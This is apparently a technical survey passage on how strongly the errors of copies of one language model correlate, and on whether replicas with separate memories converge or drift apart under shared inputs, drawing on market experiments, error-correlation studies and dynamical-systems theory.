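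Separate draws are therefore the more realistic assumption for replicas on ordinary vLLM servers, except perhaps just after a restart or when an operator has fixed the seed. Closed commercial services may handle seeds differently. An operator who can log the seeds could check this by sending the same prompt to several replicas at a fairly high temperature. Matching answers on prompts that normally produce varied text would point to shared draws, or to the service returning one stored answer to everyone.

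## How strongly do the errors of same-model copies correlate?

When copies of one model answer the same questions with separate random draws, their failure correlation ρ usually lies between about 0.6 and 0.95. At these values, even thirty copies count as fewer than two independent ones. Different models also tend to fail on the same questions, with a ρ of about 0.4 in the most direct comparison. Most of these figures come from small models on short test questions, and researchers disagree about how much of the correlation question difficulty explains.

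### Ten copies in a prediction market

Begin and colleagues ran their market with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. For each question, an agent was given one right answer, one wrong answer and the current market prices. It chose an answer, stated its confidence, and bought shares if that confidence was higher than the price. The agents traded one at a time in random order. Each trial had 50 questions, with three rounds of trading per question. Each agent began with $100 and kept its winnings from one question to the next.

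The average error correlation (ρ) between two honest agents was 0.70, so ten agents counted as about 1.4 independent ones. The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone. The margins of error overlap, so the market may not have been worse than a single agent, but it showed no improvement. If the ten agents had failed independently, a simple majority would have been right about 90% of the time.

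Adding agents did not help. As the market grew from 5 agents to 40, its accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 69.6%, and the effective number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48.

The agents could influence each other through the market price, which might have caused some of this correlation. When Begin and colleagues ran the agents separately, without a market, the average ρ between runs of the same model was 0.68 across four small models, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. Llama's ρ was between 0.60 and 0.70 in the market experiments, so the price can account for only a small part of the correlation.

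Some agents had instructions to work out the truth and bet against it. Their ρ with the honest agents was −0.33, although both groups had the same weights and saw the same questions. ρ could be negative because the groups had different instructions.

### Preference training

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. They compared Tulu 3, a family of open models from AllenAI, before and after this step. ρ rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the one with 70 billion. Further training that rewarded answers a program could check made little difference.

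A second pair of models, from Princeton, showed a larger rise, from 0.18 to 0.64. But the first of these models was right only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that guesses on every question has nearly the same failure probability on all of them, so its copies fail almost independently. The low starting value is therefore weak evidence of how copies of a useful model behave.

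Begin and colleagues say the rise occurs because preference training concentrates a model's answers on the ones it has learned to prefer. Copies then give the same answer more often, even with separate draws. The failure probability p(x) moves closer to 0 or 1 on each question, which leaves less private noise to make the copies differ.

A higher ρ does not always mean more joint failures. The accuracy figures for Tulu 3 make it possible to work out how often two copies would both fail:

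| Tulu 3 version | One copy fails | ρ | Two copies both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before preference training | 35.6% | 0.56 | 25% |
| 8B, after | 33.3% | 0.80 | 29% |
| 70B, before preference training | 32.1% | 0.47 | 20% |
| 70B, after | 21.9% | 0.75 | 18% |

In the larger model, the joint failure rate fell slightly because the model improved so much. It would have fallen to about 13% if ρ had stayed at 0.47. Preference training therefore made each copy more reliable but removed much of the benefit of having a second one.

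### Temperature, roles and mixed models

Begin and colleagues tried several ways to make the agents fail more independently, the simplest of which was raising the temperature. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered ρ from 0.85 to 0.54, while accuracy fell only from 71.2% to 69.3%. At 1.5, ρ dropped to 0.21 and ten agents were equivalent to 3.4 independent ones, but accuracy also dropped, to 61.9%.

From these figures, two copies would both fail on about 26% of questions at a temperature of 0.3, 21% at 1.0 and 20% at 1.5, so the last increase in temperature barely reduced shared failures. It made the copies' errors much less correlated mainly because each copy made additional mistakes of its own.

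The other methods gave the agents different settings, instructions or weights. In one market, the agents' temperatures ranged from 0.2 to 1.8. In another, each agent had its own role, such as a sceptic or a subject expert. Begin and colleagues also measured the correlation between different models, as a guide to what a mixed team could achieve.

| Ten agents | ρ | N_eff | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
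| Same model, same settings | 0.60 | 1.6 | 70.4% |
| Different temperatures | 0.45 | 2.0 | 66.0% |
| Different roles | 0.44 | 2.1 | 73.2% |
| Different models | 0.40 | 2.2 | Not given |

Roles were the most attractive option for a team with only one model because they lowered ρ without reducing accuracy. The apparent gain in accuracy, from 70.4% to 73.2%, is well within the margin of error.

The figure for different models assumes that no two of the ten agents share a model. A team of five Llama copies and five Qwen copies would contain many same-model pairs. With the average correlations Begin and colleagues measured, it would count as about 1.9 independent agents. They report about 2.3 for a mixture of these two models, which could be right only if the errors of Llama and Qwen correlate less than those of the average pair of different models.

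These results come from one test with two possible answers per question, and all the models have 7 to 9 billion parameters except the 70-billion version of Tulu 3. TruthfulQA may also inflate ρ, because its questions target errors common in human writing, and models probably learned many of those errors from the same kinds of text.

### Other tasks and larger teams

Other tests have produced higher correlations. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) studied teams of up to 30 copies, mainly using Qwen2.5-7B at a low temperature of 0.4. The copies first answered alone, then revised their answers twice.

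In the first round, before the copies had any contact, ρ was 0.96 on a set of hard academic questions and 0.92 on the science test GPQA. Thirty copies were therefore equivalent to fewer than 1.1 independent copies. Both tests were multiple choice. The low temperature probably explains part of the difference from Begin and colleagues' results, since they used a temperature of 0.7 in their main experiments.

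For the later rounds, Bertalanič and Fortuna calculated the effective team size from how varied the answers were. A team whose answers are as varied as six equally common answers has an effective size of six. The table gives the results for 30 copies after the last round. The copies saw one another's answers in a debate, but only their own in self-correction.

| Task | Debate | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|
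| Hard academic questions, multiple choice | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Hard arithmetic problems, free answers | 1.8 | 6.1 |

On arithmetic, the copies often gave different answers, but they tended to be wrong on the same problems. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured a ρ of 0.69 for these copies, which means that thirty of them count as only 1.4 independent copies. The 6.1 for arithmetic is higher because it measures variety among answers, and copies that all fail on a problem can still give different wrong answers.

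Errors in numerical estimates also correlate strongly between copies of one model. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of some quantity. They measured each error in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1. The errors of two answers from one model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from two different models.

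Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%, because the answers to each question scattered around a wrong value and their average lay close to that value. If the answers had scattered evenly around the truth, averaging would have removed 74–79% of the error.

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, math solutions, computer programs, and answers from TruthfulQA. For repeated samples from one model at a temperature of 0.7, the average error correlation was 0.84 and the median was 1.00. For open-weight models from different families, the correlation was about 0.59. A majority vote among three samples of one model brought almost no improvement.

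These values are not directly comparable with ρ. Li and Hai assume that the model approves when a hidden score falls on one side of a threshold. They estimate the correlation between these scores, which is higher than the correlation between the decisions. For models that fail on half of their cases, 0.84 and 0.59 would correspond to ρ values of roughly 0.63 and 0.40, close to what Begin and colleagues found.

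| Study | What the correlation measures | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | Failures (ρ) | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Size and direction of numerical errors | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Li and Hai | Hidden scores behind decisions | 0.84 | About 0.59 |

In all three studies, copies of one model correlated more strongly with each other than different models did. But the correlation between different models was at least 59% of the correlation between copies, so much of the tendency to fail together does not come from identical weights.

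### Correlated errors in different models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of errors across models, covering more than 350 of them. It measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

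Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Replacing one accurate model with another may therefore add less independence than you would expect from their names.

This measure leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question, which ρ includes. Two models that rarely fail together can still choose the same wrong answer whenever they do, and two replicas that always fail together can give different wrong answers each time. The 60% is therefore not directly comparable to a ρ of 0.68.

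*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

The 0.77 is less striking than it seems because Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Both models' errors include the same outcome, so they correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half of the questions resolve as yes, and two forecasters pick probabilities at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, independently of the questions and each other. Their errors would still have a correlation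 of 0.86.

The correlation alone does not show that the three models act as what Spiro calls "a single oracle with noise". The average errors are better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points.

### More than question difficulty?

Spiro's result depends on what one expects from independent forecasters, and the same problem affects the whole field. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that a claim of excessive agreement always depends on a baseline model of how often independent systems would agree. Earlier studies mostly used baselines that allowed for each model's accuracy but not for each question's difficulty. With such a baseline, models that all fail on hard questions seem to depend on one another even if they are independent.

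Jo and colleagues reanalysed the same kind of leaderboard data as Kim and colleagues. They added question difficulty to the baseline using a standard method from educational testing, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Most of the excess correlation then disappeared, and for some pairs of models on Helm it became slightly negative.

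This does not settle the matter, because the method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the data has the same blind spot, the method rates the questions in it as hard, which makes the shared errors difficult to detect. Jo and colleagues found almost no excess correlation when they included only OpenAI's models, but the OpenAI models' errors began to look alike as models from other companies were added.

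Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. For example, a baseline could group questions by exactly which models fail on them. No agreement would then be left to explain within each group, but the groups would only restate the results. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance what the baseline may explain, and justify that choice.

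They conclude that some dependence is real in the Hugging Face data. The models fell into clusters that matched their developers and families better than their accuracy or the subjects they were good at. For HELM, they could not tell whether the models were independent or too similar for the method to detect any dependence.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) addresses a related objection, that models may agree on a wrong answer because it is very tempting rather than because the models are alike. For each pair of models, Tieman and Markou used the other 36 models in their study to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They found that pairs still agreed more than chance would predict, on average, but their formula uses each model's overall error rate to predict how often both would be wrong. Models that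 merely fail on the same hard questions would therefore still appear to agree too much, so the result does not answer Jo and colleagues.

Replicas are an extreme case of this dispute because, when their answers are sampled separately, all of the correlation between their errors comes from differences in how hard the questions are for that particular model. Bertalanič and Fortuna state that independently sampled answers have a correlation of zero "by construction", yet they also measured a ρ of 0.96 for such answers. Both values are right, because zero applies to repeated answers to one question and 0.96 applies to a whole set of questions.

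Fortuna and Bertalanič tested the first of these claims on the Fermi questions. After subtracting the average error for each question and run, they found correlations between −0.01 and 0.03 among copies in the same team. If you knew that one copy had guessed higher than usual on a question, you could predict almost no better whether another had done so.

Applied to Begin and colleagues' results, different baselines give different answers:

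- Compared with agents that fail independently across the whole test, copies have an excess correlation of 0.68. This is the figure that matters to a company that wants to know how often its copies will fail together.
- Compared with different models on the same questions, the excess is roughly 0.28. This indicates how much the company might gain by using several models instead of one.
- Compared with repeated answers to the same question, the excess is about zero. This is the right baseline for finding out whether copies influence one another.

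The middle comparison probably underestimates the effect of a shared origin. The four models that Begin and colleagues compared are all small language models, and much of their training text is probably similar. Some of the 0.40 they have in common may therefore come from a weakness of such models that a very different system might not have, rather than from real difficulty.

### Frontier models in 2026

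There are few published figures for ρ between copies of the strongest current models. In the repeated coding attempts, copies of GPT-6 Astra and copies of Claude Opus 5.5 failed together to some extent, and other studies give partial evidence of correlation.

*Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) ran a Gemini model three times on each question about a set of videos. A majority vote of the three runs scored 77.4, slightly below the 78.5 of a single run. The runs often made the same mistake, such as counting one person twice because the person appeared in two shots, and the majority vote then kept the wrong answer.

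Bertalanič and Fortuna checked their results on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper commercial model. They estimated that a team of its copies, however large, would have an effective size of at most about 1.05 on arithmetic problems and 1.16 on GPQA. These estimates are based on the variety of the copies' answers, so they are not values of ρ.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which could make their wrong answers either more varied or more alike. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested this on two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing the weights. Althoubi sampled eight answers to each problem and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical.

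Reasoning raised this figure in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. On a set of competition mathematics problems, for example, it rose from 30% to 49% for the larger model. But reasoning also made the models much more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. As with preference training in the larger Tulu model, the copies failed less often but resembled one another more when they failed.

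*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports correlations of ordinary failure indicators between different frontier models. In a group of 15 models that included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average ρ between models from different companies was 0.46 on a mixture of tests and 0.38 on a harder one. The averages for models from the same company were only slightly higher, at 0.53 and 0.40. These values are close to the 0.40 that Begin and colleagues found for small models, so the correlation between different models does not seem to be limited to small ones.

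Chen then tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model that accounted for the correlation between every pair predicted only 2.3%. Pairwise correlations can therefore underestimate how often a whole group fails, as the theory in the previous section implies. The answer key may have been wrong for some of the 17 problems, which would make every model appear to fail, and with so few problems, a handful of such mistakes would matter.

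Some pairs of models are much less similar. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared ten models on 62 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.90 between the scores of eight of them, or 0.84 after adjusting for question difficulty. The other two, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other and less than 0.20 with the rest. It is hard to know how far results from such a small sample apply to other work, but they suggest that the choice of the second model matters a great deal.

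### The part due to shared input noise

None of these experiments isolates the effect of shared input noise. The copies usually received the same question in the same words, so ρ reflects both the difficulty of the task and any effect of incidental wording.

The role experiment by Begin and colleagues comes fairly close to measuring the effect of input noise. When each copy had its own role, ρ fell from 0.60 to 0.44, so about a quarter of the correlation depended on the copies having the same instructions. But a role, unlike a typo or an extra space, is a deliberate change, and it may affect how an agent reasons. The experiment shows that differences in input can make copies less alike, but not how much incidental noise contributes in ordinary use.

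Fortuna and Bertalanič found a similar effect by accident. Their main experiment used two versions of the instructions, and some models received different versions in different runs. Copies in a team came from the same run, so they tended to share a version. When they subtracted only the average error for each question, the remaining errors of teammates had a correlation of up to 0.65. When they subtracted the average for each question within each run, the correlation fell almost to zero.

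In this case, a shared feature of the input, separate from the question, made copies err in the same direction. In the six models it affected, it accounted for at most 11% of the total variation in error. The two versions also differed by more than ordinary noise, since the revised version made the models noticeably more accurate.

The correlation disappeared once the analysis accounted for the shared instructions, so there was no sign that the copies had also drifted together. But these experiments were not designed to detect such drift. The copies in the first round had no earlier answers in their contexts, and those that later revised their answers all started from the same prompt rather than from different histories.

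## Do replicas with memory converge or drift apart under the same inputs?

Replicas with memory converge if new input gradually outweighs what they carry from the past, and drift apart if small differences grow as each replica reads its own output. Researchers have observed both kinds of behaviour in single language models running in a loop. However, no published experiment seems to have given replicas with different histories the same random inputs, so the evidence on synchronisation is indirect.

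### How a system can forget its start

Let xₜ be the state that a replica carries forward after step t, and uₜ the input it receives at that step. The new state depends on the previous state and the new input:

xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁, uₜ).

Replicas of one model have the same f, and in the case that matters here they also receive the same uₜ. If their states differ by a small amount δ, each step multiplies δ by the slope of f at the current state (or by a table of slopes, if the state consists of many numbers). For such a system, the Lyapunov exponent is a rate per step:

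λ = (1/n) ln(|δₙ|/|δ₀|), for a large number of steps n.

λ depends on the inputs as well as on the model, because the inputs affect which states the replicas pass through. The same replicas might converge under one stream of inputs and drift apart under another.

Much of the theory comes from recurrent neural networks, which update a fixed-length list of numbers with every new input. According to *Echoes of the Past* (Ortega and Rossmannek, 2025), the first physical version was a bucket of water, which turned sounds into ripples on its surface. Old ripples die away, so two buckets that receive the same sound will soon look alike, even if someone stirred one beforehand.

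A network has the echo state property if every input sequence with an infinitely long past is compatible with exactly one sequence of states. The current state then depends only on the inputs. Ortega and Rossmannek distinguish this property from two kinds of forgetting. In state forgetting, two copies converge from any pair of starting states when they receive the same inputs. In input forgetting, copies that received different inputs in the past converge once their inputs agree. Input forgetting is the relevant kind for two invoice replicas that process different invoices for a month and then switch to a common stream.

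*Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (2025) uses the term "fading memory" for much the same behaviour, although Ortega and Rossmannek define that term differently. Ortega and Rossmannek prove that some of these properties imply others under certain conditions, and give counterexamples where an implication fails. Researchers have often treated all these properties as interchangeable. The simplest way to guarantee forgetting is for every input to shrink every difference by at least a fixed proportion. If each step removes at least 10% of the difference, less than 1% is left after 44 steps.

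A negative λ does not guarantee convergence, as a single artificial neuron shows. At each step, its state x changes to tanh(2x + u), where u is the input and tanh is an S-shaped function that maps any number to one between −1 and 1. Without input, the neuron settles at about 0.96 if it starts above zero and at about −0.96 if it starts below. Near either value, a small difference shrinks to about a sixth of its size at every step, so λ is about −1.8. But two such neurons that start on opposite sides of zero settle at different values and never converge.

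Weak shared input does not bring the two neurons together either. While u stays between −0.53 and 0.53, each settled neuron stays on its own side. But a single shared input of 3 puts both on the positive side. The gap between them falls from 1.92 to about 0.2 in that step, and to less than 0.01 within two more. Whether their different starting states keep them apart therefore depends on the strength of the shared input.

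Large recurrent networks with random connections are chaotic without input. Kanaka Rajan, Larry Abbott and Haim Sompolinsky showed in 2010 that a strong enough periodic input can also suppress this chaos completely, most easily at an intermediate frequency. Two copies of such a network could then follow the same input instead of drifting apart. Because the input was periodic rather than random, the result is closer to locking than to synchronisation by noise.

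### A language model that reads its own average

Choosing one token at a time makes a language model's output change in jumps. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, removed this choice. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Jones's loop averages the embeddings of all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds this average back as the next input. Each new average replaces the old one, so the input is always the same prompt followed by a single averaged embedding. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the state of the loop is 896 numbers.

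Some loops contract and settle into a repeating text, such as "is it is it", while others are chaotic. Jones moved loops between the two behaviours by changing the temperature and by steering the model, which means adding a fixed vector to its internal activity. Changing the temperature alone produced chaos in 11 of 14 models. With steering, chaos also appeared in models with about 70 billion parameters.

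The formula for the loop's slope shows where small differences can grow:

slope = (1/T) × Σ × J.

J describes how strongly the network's final internal state responds to a change in the averaged token. T is the temperature, and Σ is the covariance of the token embeddings. Σ is large when several tokens have a good chance of coming next, and a small change in their probabilities then moves the averaged token a long way. In the smallest model, the growth that steering added came mainly from this competition between tokens.

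If the temperature T is high enough, the factor 1/T makes every difference shrink, and the loop reaches the same state from any start. Jones's proof of this requires temperatures in the thousands, far above any normal setting. At a very low temperature, one token usually dominates, so Σ almost vanishes and differences also shrink. In four long runs without steering, chaos appeared at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9. This range includes 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged.

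Even when a loop is contracting, where it ends up may depend on where it starts. Jones proved that two repeating texts are both stable at one combination of temperature and steering: "is it" and a paragraph that consists of "The existence". Two replicas that start near different texts would never converge, like the neurons on opposite sides of zero. In one region that Jones mapped in detail, two families of loops coexisted at about 20% of the settings.

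Two loops can also produce the same text while their states differ. At one setting, the most probable tokens repeated the same cycle of seven while the state was chaotic, with a λ of 0.091 per step. Someone comparing only these tokens in two such loops could wrongly conclude that their states had synchronised.

### When rounding errors grow

The computers that run a language model usually process requests in batches. Changing how requests are grouped can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and so how it rounds the results. Jones used these rounding differences as a tiny source of private noise. He ran each loop of the smallest model twice from the same start, changing only the batch layout. Both runs used float64, a number format with about 16 significant digits.

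| Loops in the smallest model | Chaotic | Contracting |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 192 | 192 |
| States came to differ by more than 1% | 190 | 10 |
| Text came to differ | 173 | 7 |

The chaotic loops separated at about the rate their λ predicted. With a λ of 0.3 per step, a rounding error of one part in 10¹⁵ grows to 1% in about 100 steps. When Jones kept the shapes of the calculations fixed, all repeated runs were identical to the last digit, so the batch layout must have caused the differences. Three larger models gave similar results. All 68 of their chaotic loops separated, but only one of 68 contracting loops did.

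Language models commonly run in bfloat16, which has only two or three significant digits. In this format, both kinds of loop separated within one or two steps at almost every setting. The rounding errors are probably too large and too frequent for contraction to keep the states within 1% of each other.

This experiment resembles Mainen and Sejnowski's recordings under constant current, where only private noise made the trials differ. Neither experiment tests whether common noise can bring together units that start far apart. Jones also coupled pairs of loops through their averaged tokens, but that tests interaction between the loops rather than the effect of common noise.

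### Ordinary decoding and reasoning models

Jones's loop differs from normal text generation, which feeds back one chosen token instead of an average and has a growing context. Jones therefore also tested how often the batch layout changed the answers to 256 school mathematics problems.

Qwen2.5-7B changed 2.3% of its answers when it used ordinary written reasoning and always chose the most probable token. It changed 21% with Soft Thinking, a published method that feeds averaged tokens back into the model during reasoning. When Jones gave both runs the same recorded averages, so that differences in the averaged tokens could not feed back, only 6% changed. Soft Thinking got just 22–30% of answers right here, compared with 89% for ordinary reasoning, so its answers may have been unusually easy to change.

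Jones then tested three models trained to reason at length, which answered 74–90% of the problems correctly. The table gives the share of answers that changed with the batch layout.

| Reasoning model | Averaged tokens | Ordinary sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.5% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.9% | 21.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 19.5% | 19.9% |

Of these 293 changes, 290 happened on problems where the model reached a length limit in at least one of the two runs. When it finished within the limits both times, the answer changed in only 3 of 957 cases. Small numerical differences may therefore alter how long a model reasons more often than they alter its conclusion. But in a further run with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and a higher limit, 17.2% of the ordinary sampled answers still changed.

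Chaos in the averaged loop is also a poor predictor of how often the model makes mistakes. Across 4,000 multiplication problems, Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts that made its averaged loop chaotic, but the gap disappeared once Jones controlled for problem difficulty. A company could not use λ from such a loop to predict which of its replicas will fail.

### Reasoning that stays the same and then splits

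Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, studied how two runs of a reasoning model come to differ. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and always chose the most probable token, so the runs had no sampling noise. They then changed the prompt's embeddings by amounts too small to correspond to a different word.

In about 90% of pairs, the two runs first wrote the same tokens. The internal difference sometimes shrank during this time, so an estimate of λ from the first part of the run would have been negative. At some step, the difference was just large enough to change which token ranked highest. The different token entered the context and affected every later step, and the texts quickly separated.

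The difference grew in jumps, so a single exponential rate described it poorly. Jaca and colleagues suggest instead counting the tokens until two runs first choose different tokens. This measure is also more practical for deployed replicas, because an operator can read it from the text. It does not show whether the runs later reach the same answer.

Small differences between replicas therefore stay hidden until one changes which token is chosen, and the replicas then suddenly differ much more. This is similar to the jump in the phase sensitivity of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron.

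### Why a growing context keeps differences

A push to an oscillator replaces its old phase, whereas a language model adds each new token to its existing context. Farid (2026) points out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that the state during generation is therefore the whole context, which never returns to an earlier state. If two replicas begin with different sentences and keep their full contexts, those contexts will always differ, no matter how much identical text they receive afterwards.

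The replicas could still come to behave alike if the early sentences stopped affecting their answers. A better measure of convergence is therefore the difference between the probabilities the replicas give to possible answers to the same question. Two replicas would have converged for practical purposes if these probabilities became nearly equal, even if one context still began with a note about customs duty and the other with a complaint from a supplier.

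How fast the influence of old text fades depends on attention, the mechanism by which a model takes information from earlier tokens. If attention were spread evenly over the context and only the first 100 tokens differed, those tokens would receive 10% of the attention after 1,000 tokens and 1% after 10,000. Their influence would fade ever more slowly, and the long-run exponential rate λ would be zero. Real attention is selective, so a relevant early sentence may keep a strong influence for much longer. If the invoice replica reads that a supplier has changed its bank account, it should use that information whenever the supplier sends another invoice.

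Irrelevant text in a prompt can also change how a model acts. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, gave GPT-5.4 mini numbers describing positions on a circle and asked it to move forward, stay or move back. They then repeated the question with the same numbers and added text unrelated to the task. The added text changed the action probabilities by 0.41 on average, on a scale from 0 (identical probabilities) to 1 (no overlap). Repeated measurements with the same text differed by only 0.07.

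Two replicas at a distance of 0.41 would choose different actions in at least about four out of ten cases, even if they shared their random draws. The added text also changed the prompt's length and the position of the numbers, so its content may not have caused the difference. But leftover text in a long context also changes both.

Replicas also diverge because each one samples its words separately. If one replica picks an unusual word, that word stays in its context and can affect many later answers. Repetition loops are an extreme example. Farid found in small models that a repeated phrase becomes harder to escape the more often it has appeared, until the effect levels off. He tried several ways of adjusting the sampling to break these loops in GPT-2. They removed the exact repetitions, but the text was no more coherent than with the best fixed temperature. He attributes this to the loop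 being stored in the context.

### Cutting or rewriting the context

A limited context can erase old differences completely. Suppose each invoice replica keeps only its standing instructions and the last 50 messages from a common feed. After 50 messages, all replicas have exactly the same context, whatever they read before, whereas two oscillators would only get closer and closer.

The outcome is different if the replicas also keep their own answers. An old sentence may affect an answer before the sentence drops out of the context, and that answer may affect the next one. If this influence had an 80% chance of surviving each complete replacement of the context, it would survive ten replacements in about 11% of cases. It could last indefinitely if a replica wrote the sentence or an affected answer to a file that it kept reading.

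Jaca and colleagues tested the effect of a limited window on their tiny differences. They allowed each token to attend only to the last w tokens, and found that the result did not change steadily with w:

- With a window of one token, a token could attend only to itself. The change in the prompt could not spread, so the runs stayed the same.
- With a very small window, the changed prompt made up most of what the first new tokens could attend to, and the runs split almost at once.
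- With a medium window, there was enough identical text to keep the first tokens the same. These tokens then filled the window, the changed prompt dropped out, and the runs never split.
- With a large window, the prompt remained within reach and the runs eventually split.

The medium window shows how truncation can erase a difference between runs. Each layer can carry the difference one window further, so the runs may have to write the same text for several windows, while the difference is still present, before it is gone. That was possible for changes smaller than a word, but replicas with weeks of different history may never write the same text for long enough.

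Some agents replace old context with a summary. This could remove accidental differences between replicas, such as two wordings of the same instruction. But a summary that keeps important facts may also keep an important mistake. If each replica randomly samples its own summary, the summaries may add new differences.

In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) studied loops in which each output replaces the previous text. Tacheny used a sentence encoder to turn each text into a vector and measured how similar successive texts were in meaning. The same model behaved differently depending on the instruction. The loop contracted and stayed in one region of meaning when the model was told to paraphrase the text, but kept moving and formed no stable cluster when it was told to negate the text.

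A paraphrasing loop can become stable and still retain the meaning of its first sentence, though. Paraphrasing is supposed to preserve meaning, so a loop that starts with a sentence about rain and one that starts with a sentence about taxes should settle in different places. To find out whether replicas converge, an experimenter has to compare loops with different starts.

### Synchronisation by noise inside a transformer

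*Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models* (Agazzi, Bruno and colleagues, 2026) contains a theorem on synchronisation by noise in transformers, the type of network that most language models use. The theorem concerns tokens inside one network rather than separate replicas. It describes how the tokens' representations change as they pass through the layers, so time in the theorem means depth in the network. A transformer runs through all its layers again for every token it writes.

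In each layer, attention couples the tokens by letting them influence one another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) applies the same function to every token separately. Before training, the MLP weights are random and differ from layer to layer, so the MLPs act on the tokens as common noise.

Agazzi and colleagues treat each token as a point on a sphere in d dimensions. They show that in a very deep and wide network, the points move almost as they would under continuous random pushes. Let S be a measure of how far apart the points are, which is zero only if they all coincide. The theorem states that its average satisfies

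E[S(t)] ≤ e^((ε − r)t) E[S(0)],

where t is depth, r is a positive rate due to the common noise, and ε limits how fast attention can drive the points apart. If r is larger than ε, the tokens converge exponentially on average. The common noise can therefore overcome weak repulsion between tokens.

The theorem also requires that the random function not be odd. An odd function gives opposite points on the sphere exactly opposite pushes, so they stay opposite. In a simulation with an odd function, the tokens gathered at two points instead of one, just as oscillators with Z = sin 2φ gather at two opposite phases.

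Convergence can be slow. For a common choice of MLP without bias terms, the formula for small differences gives λ = −1/(2d) in d dimensions. Agazzi and colleagues simulated 64 tokens in 4 dimensions over 2,000 layers, or 20 units of time in their model. Over that depth, a small difference would typically shrink by about 92% in 4 dimensions, but by only about 1% in 896 dimensions. Random bias terms can make convergence much faster.

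Trained networks may behave differently. Farid measured how closely the representations of tokens in GPT-2 were aligned, on a scale from 0 to 1. With random weights, alignment rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the layers, much as the theory suggests. In the trained model, alignment started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87, so the representations did not converge in a comparable way.

The theorem gives no reason to expect that trained replicas with different histories will converge as they receive more messages. The same argument could in principle apply to tokens in separate replicas, because they pass through the same weights, and their representations would then become more alike within a single pass through the network. But this would also happen to any two different inputs. The model's answer would then hardly depend on its input, whereas a useful model has to preserve differences between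 inputs.

### The missing experiment

The experiment by Ezaki and colleagues comes closest to a direct test because it measured synchronisation in groups of language-model agents. But the agents were coupled, since they could read one another's positions, and they had no common random input. Every request was also stateless, so the agents had no earlier conversations to forget. Farid's review of about 200 papers lists no direct test either. Its only synchronisation entry for text generation concerns models that interact.

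To test this directly, an experimenter could send the same random messages to unconnected replicas with different histories. After each message, the experimenter would copy each replica's context, ask the copy a test question, and compare the answer probabilities across replicas. Using a copy would keep the question out of the replica's own memory. Sampling each replica's output with separate random draws would show what happens in ordinary use, while sharing the draws would add a second source of common noise.

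The test would also need a control group in which every replica receives its own random messages. Replicas might converge just because they share the same weights and instructions, as Jones's loops do at very high temperatures without any random input. Common noise would explain only the convergence beyond what occurs in the control group.

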